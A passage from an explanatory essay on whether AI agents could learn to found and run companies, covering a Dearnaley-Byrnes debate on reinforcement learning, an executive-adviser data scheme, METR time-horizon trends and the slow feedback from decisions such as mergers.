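Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI safety, argued that developers could avoid reinforcement learning by training a model on examples labelled as good or bad behaviour. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, replied in 2025 that people want an AI that can invent a new kind of business, found the company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Nobody would have examples of a truly new business to label.

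Dearnaley suggested starting with a complete record of a successful founder's thoughts, words, emails and actions over several years. A developer could use reinforcement learning to reward the decisions that led to a funding round, a rise in sales or a good hire. Alternatively, the developer could add the record to the model's training text, mark the unwise parts and explain what the founder should have done. Dearnaley thought such records would be useful but not enough on their own.

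Byrnes doubted that this would produce the AI he had described. He also said that the records can't exist, because founders have too many thoughts to write down, and most of those thoughts aren't in English. Besides, Jeff Bezos never trained on such records, and he can't have learned by founding thousands of companies and seeing which ones grew, because Amazon was the first company he founded.

Byrnes thinks Bezos's brain does use reinforcement learning, but on ideas rather than companies. Byrnes estimates that about a billion ideas have passed through his own head, and that his brain has marked each as appealing or unappealing. Over a lifetime, this teaches a person to have better ideas. On this view, an AI could learn far more from running one company than it could from the company's final result alone, provided that part of it could judge its ideas along the way. In this argument, Byrnes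 doesn't explain how to make such judgments accurate for business ideas.

Bezos is also an example chosen because he succeeded, like the successes in business-school cases. His example shows that a person can build a great company without first running other companies for practice, but it doesn't show how often that works, which an owner hiring an agent would want to know.

Dearnaley agreed that full records and a realistic simulator of a startup would both be impractical. He expected developers either to build a model capable enough to generalise to the job, or to start with an AI that advises chief executives and use it to collect training data.

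The adviser is the more practical idea. It would see the options an executive rejected and could ask for the reasons, so fewer confounders would stay hidden. It could also run trials by choosing at random between two suggestions that seemed equally good and later comparing the companies that received each one. Executives would ignore much of the advice, though. If a suggestion changed the decision at only 30% of companies, the average effect would shrink to 30% of its full size, and the trial would need about eleven times as many firms, or 6,400 per group instead of 576.

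### Twenty-seven hours of work and three years of waiting

Ngo's general systems now exist to a considerable degree. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, around September 2028.

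This is strong evidence that models can carry out long projects they never practised, and much of an executive's work consists of such projects. Most of METR's tasks involve software, but METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. An agent that can work for weeks without losing track could analyse the booking firm's records, build its payment system and run its price trials.

A firm may not learn whether a decision was good until long after the work behind it is done. Investigating a rival and negotiating to buy it might take a skilled person 80 hours, a time horizon that models would reach around May 2027 on METR's trend. Better models would shorten the investigation, but if the booking firm bought the rival that month, it still might not know until 2030 whether the purchase was a good idea.

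That wait makes it hard to train a model on mergers, but the model might still decide well about them if the judgement it gained from quick, checkable tasks carried over to slow ones. Human executives also choose before they know the result, using what they learned from other decisions. The shop results are some evidence that a model's judgement doesn't carry over this way, because Fable 5.2 is among the strongest public models and still sold less effectively than a typical business run by people. But the shops mostly tested selling and remembering over days or months, and nobody has yet compared models with experienced executives on a large set of mergers or reorganisations.

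Such a comparison could begin before the final results are known. Executives and models could forecast how many customers a merged company would keep after three months, how much the merger would have cost after six months, and how many engineers would leave within a year. Checking those forecasts would show whether the executives or the models predicted the merger's effects more accurately, but not how the company would have done without the merger.
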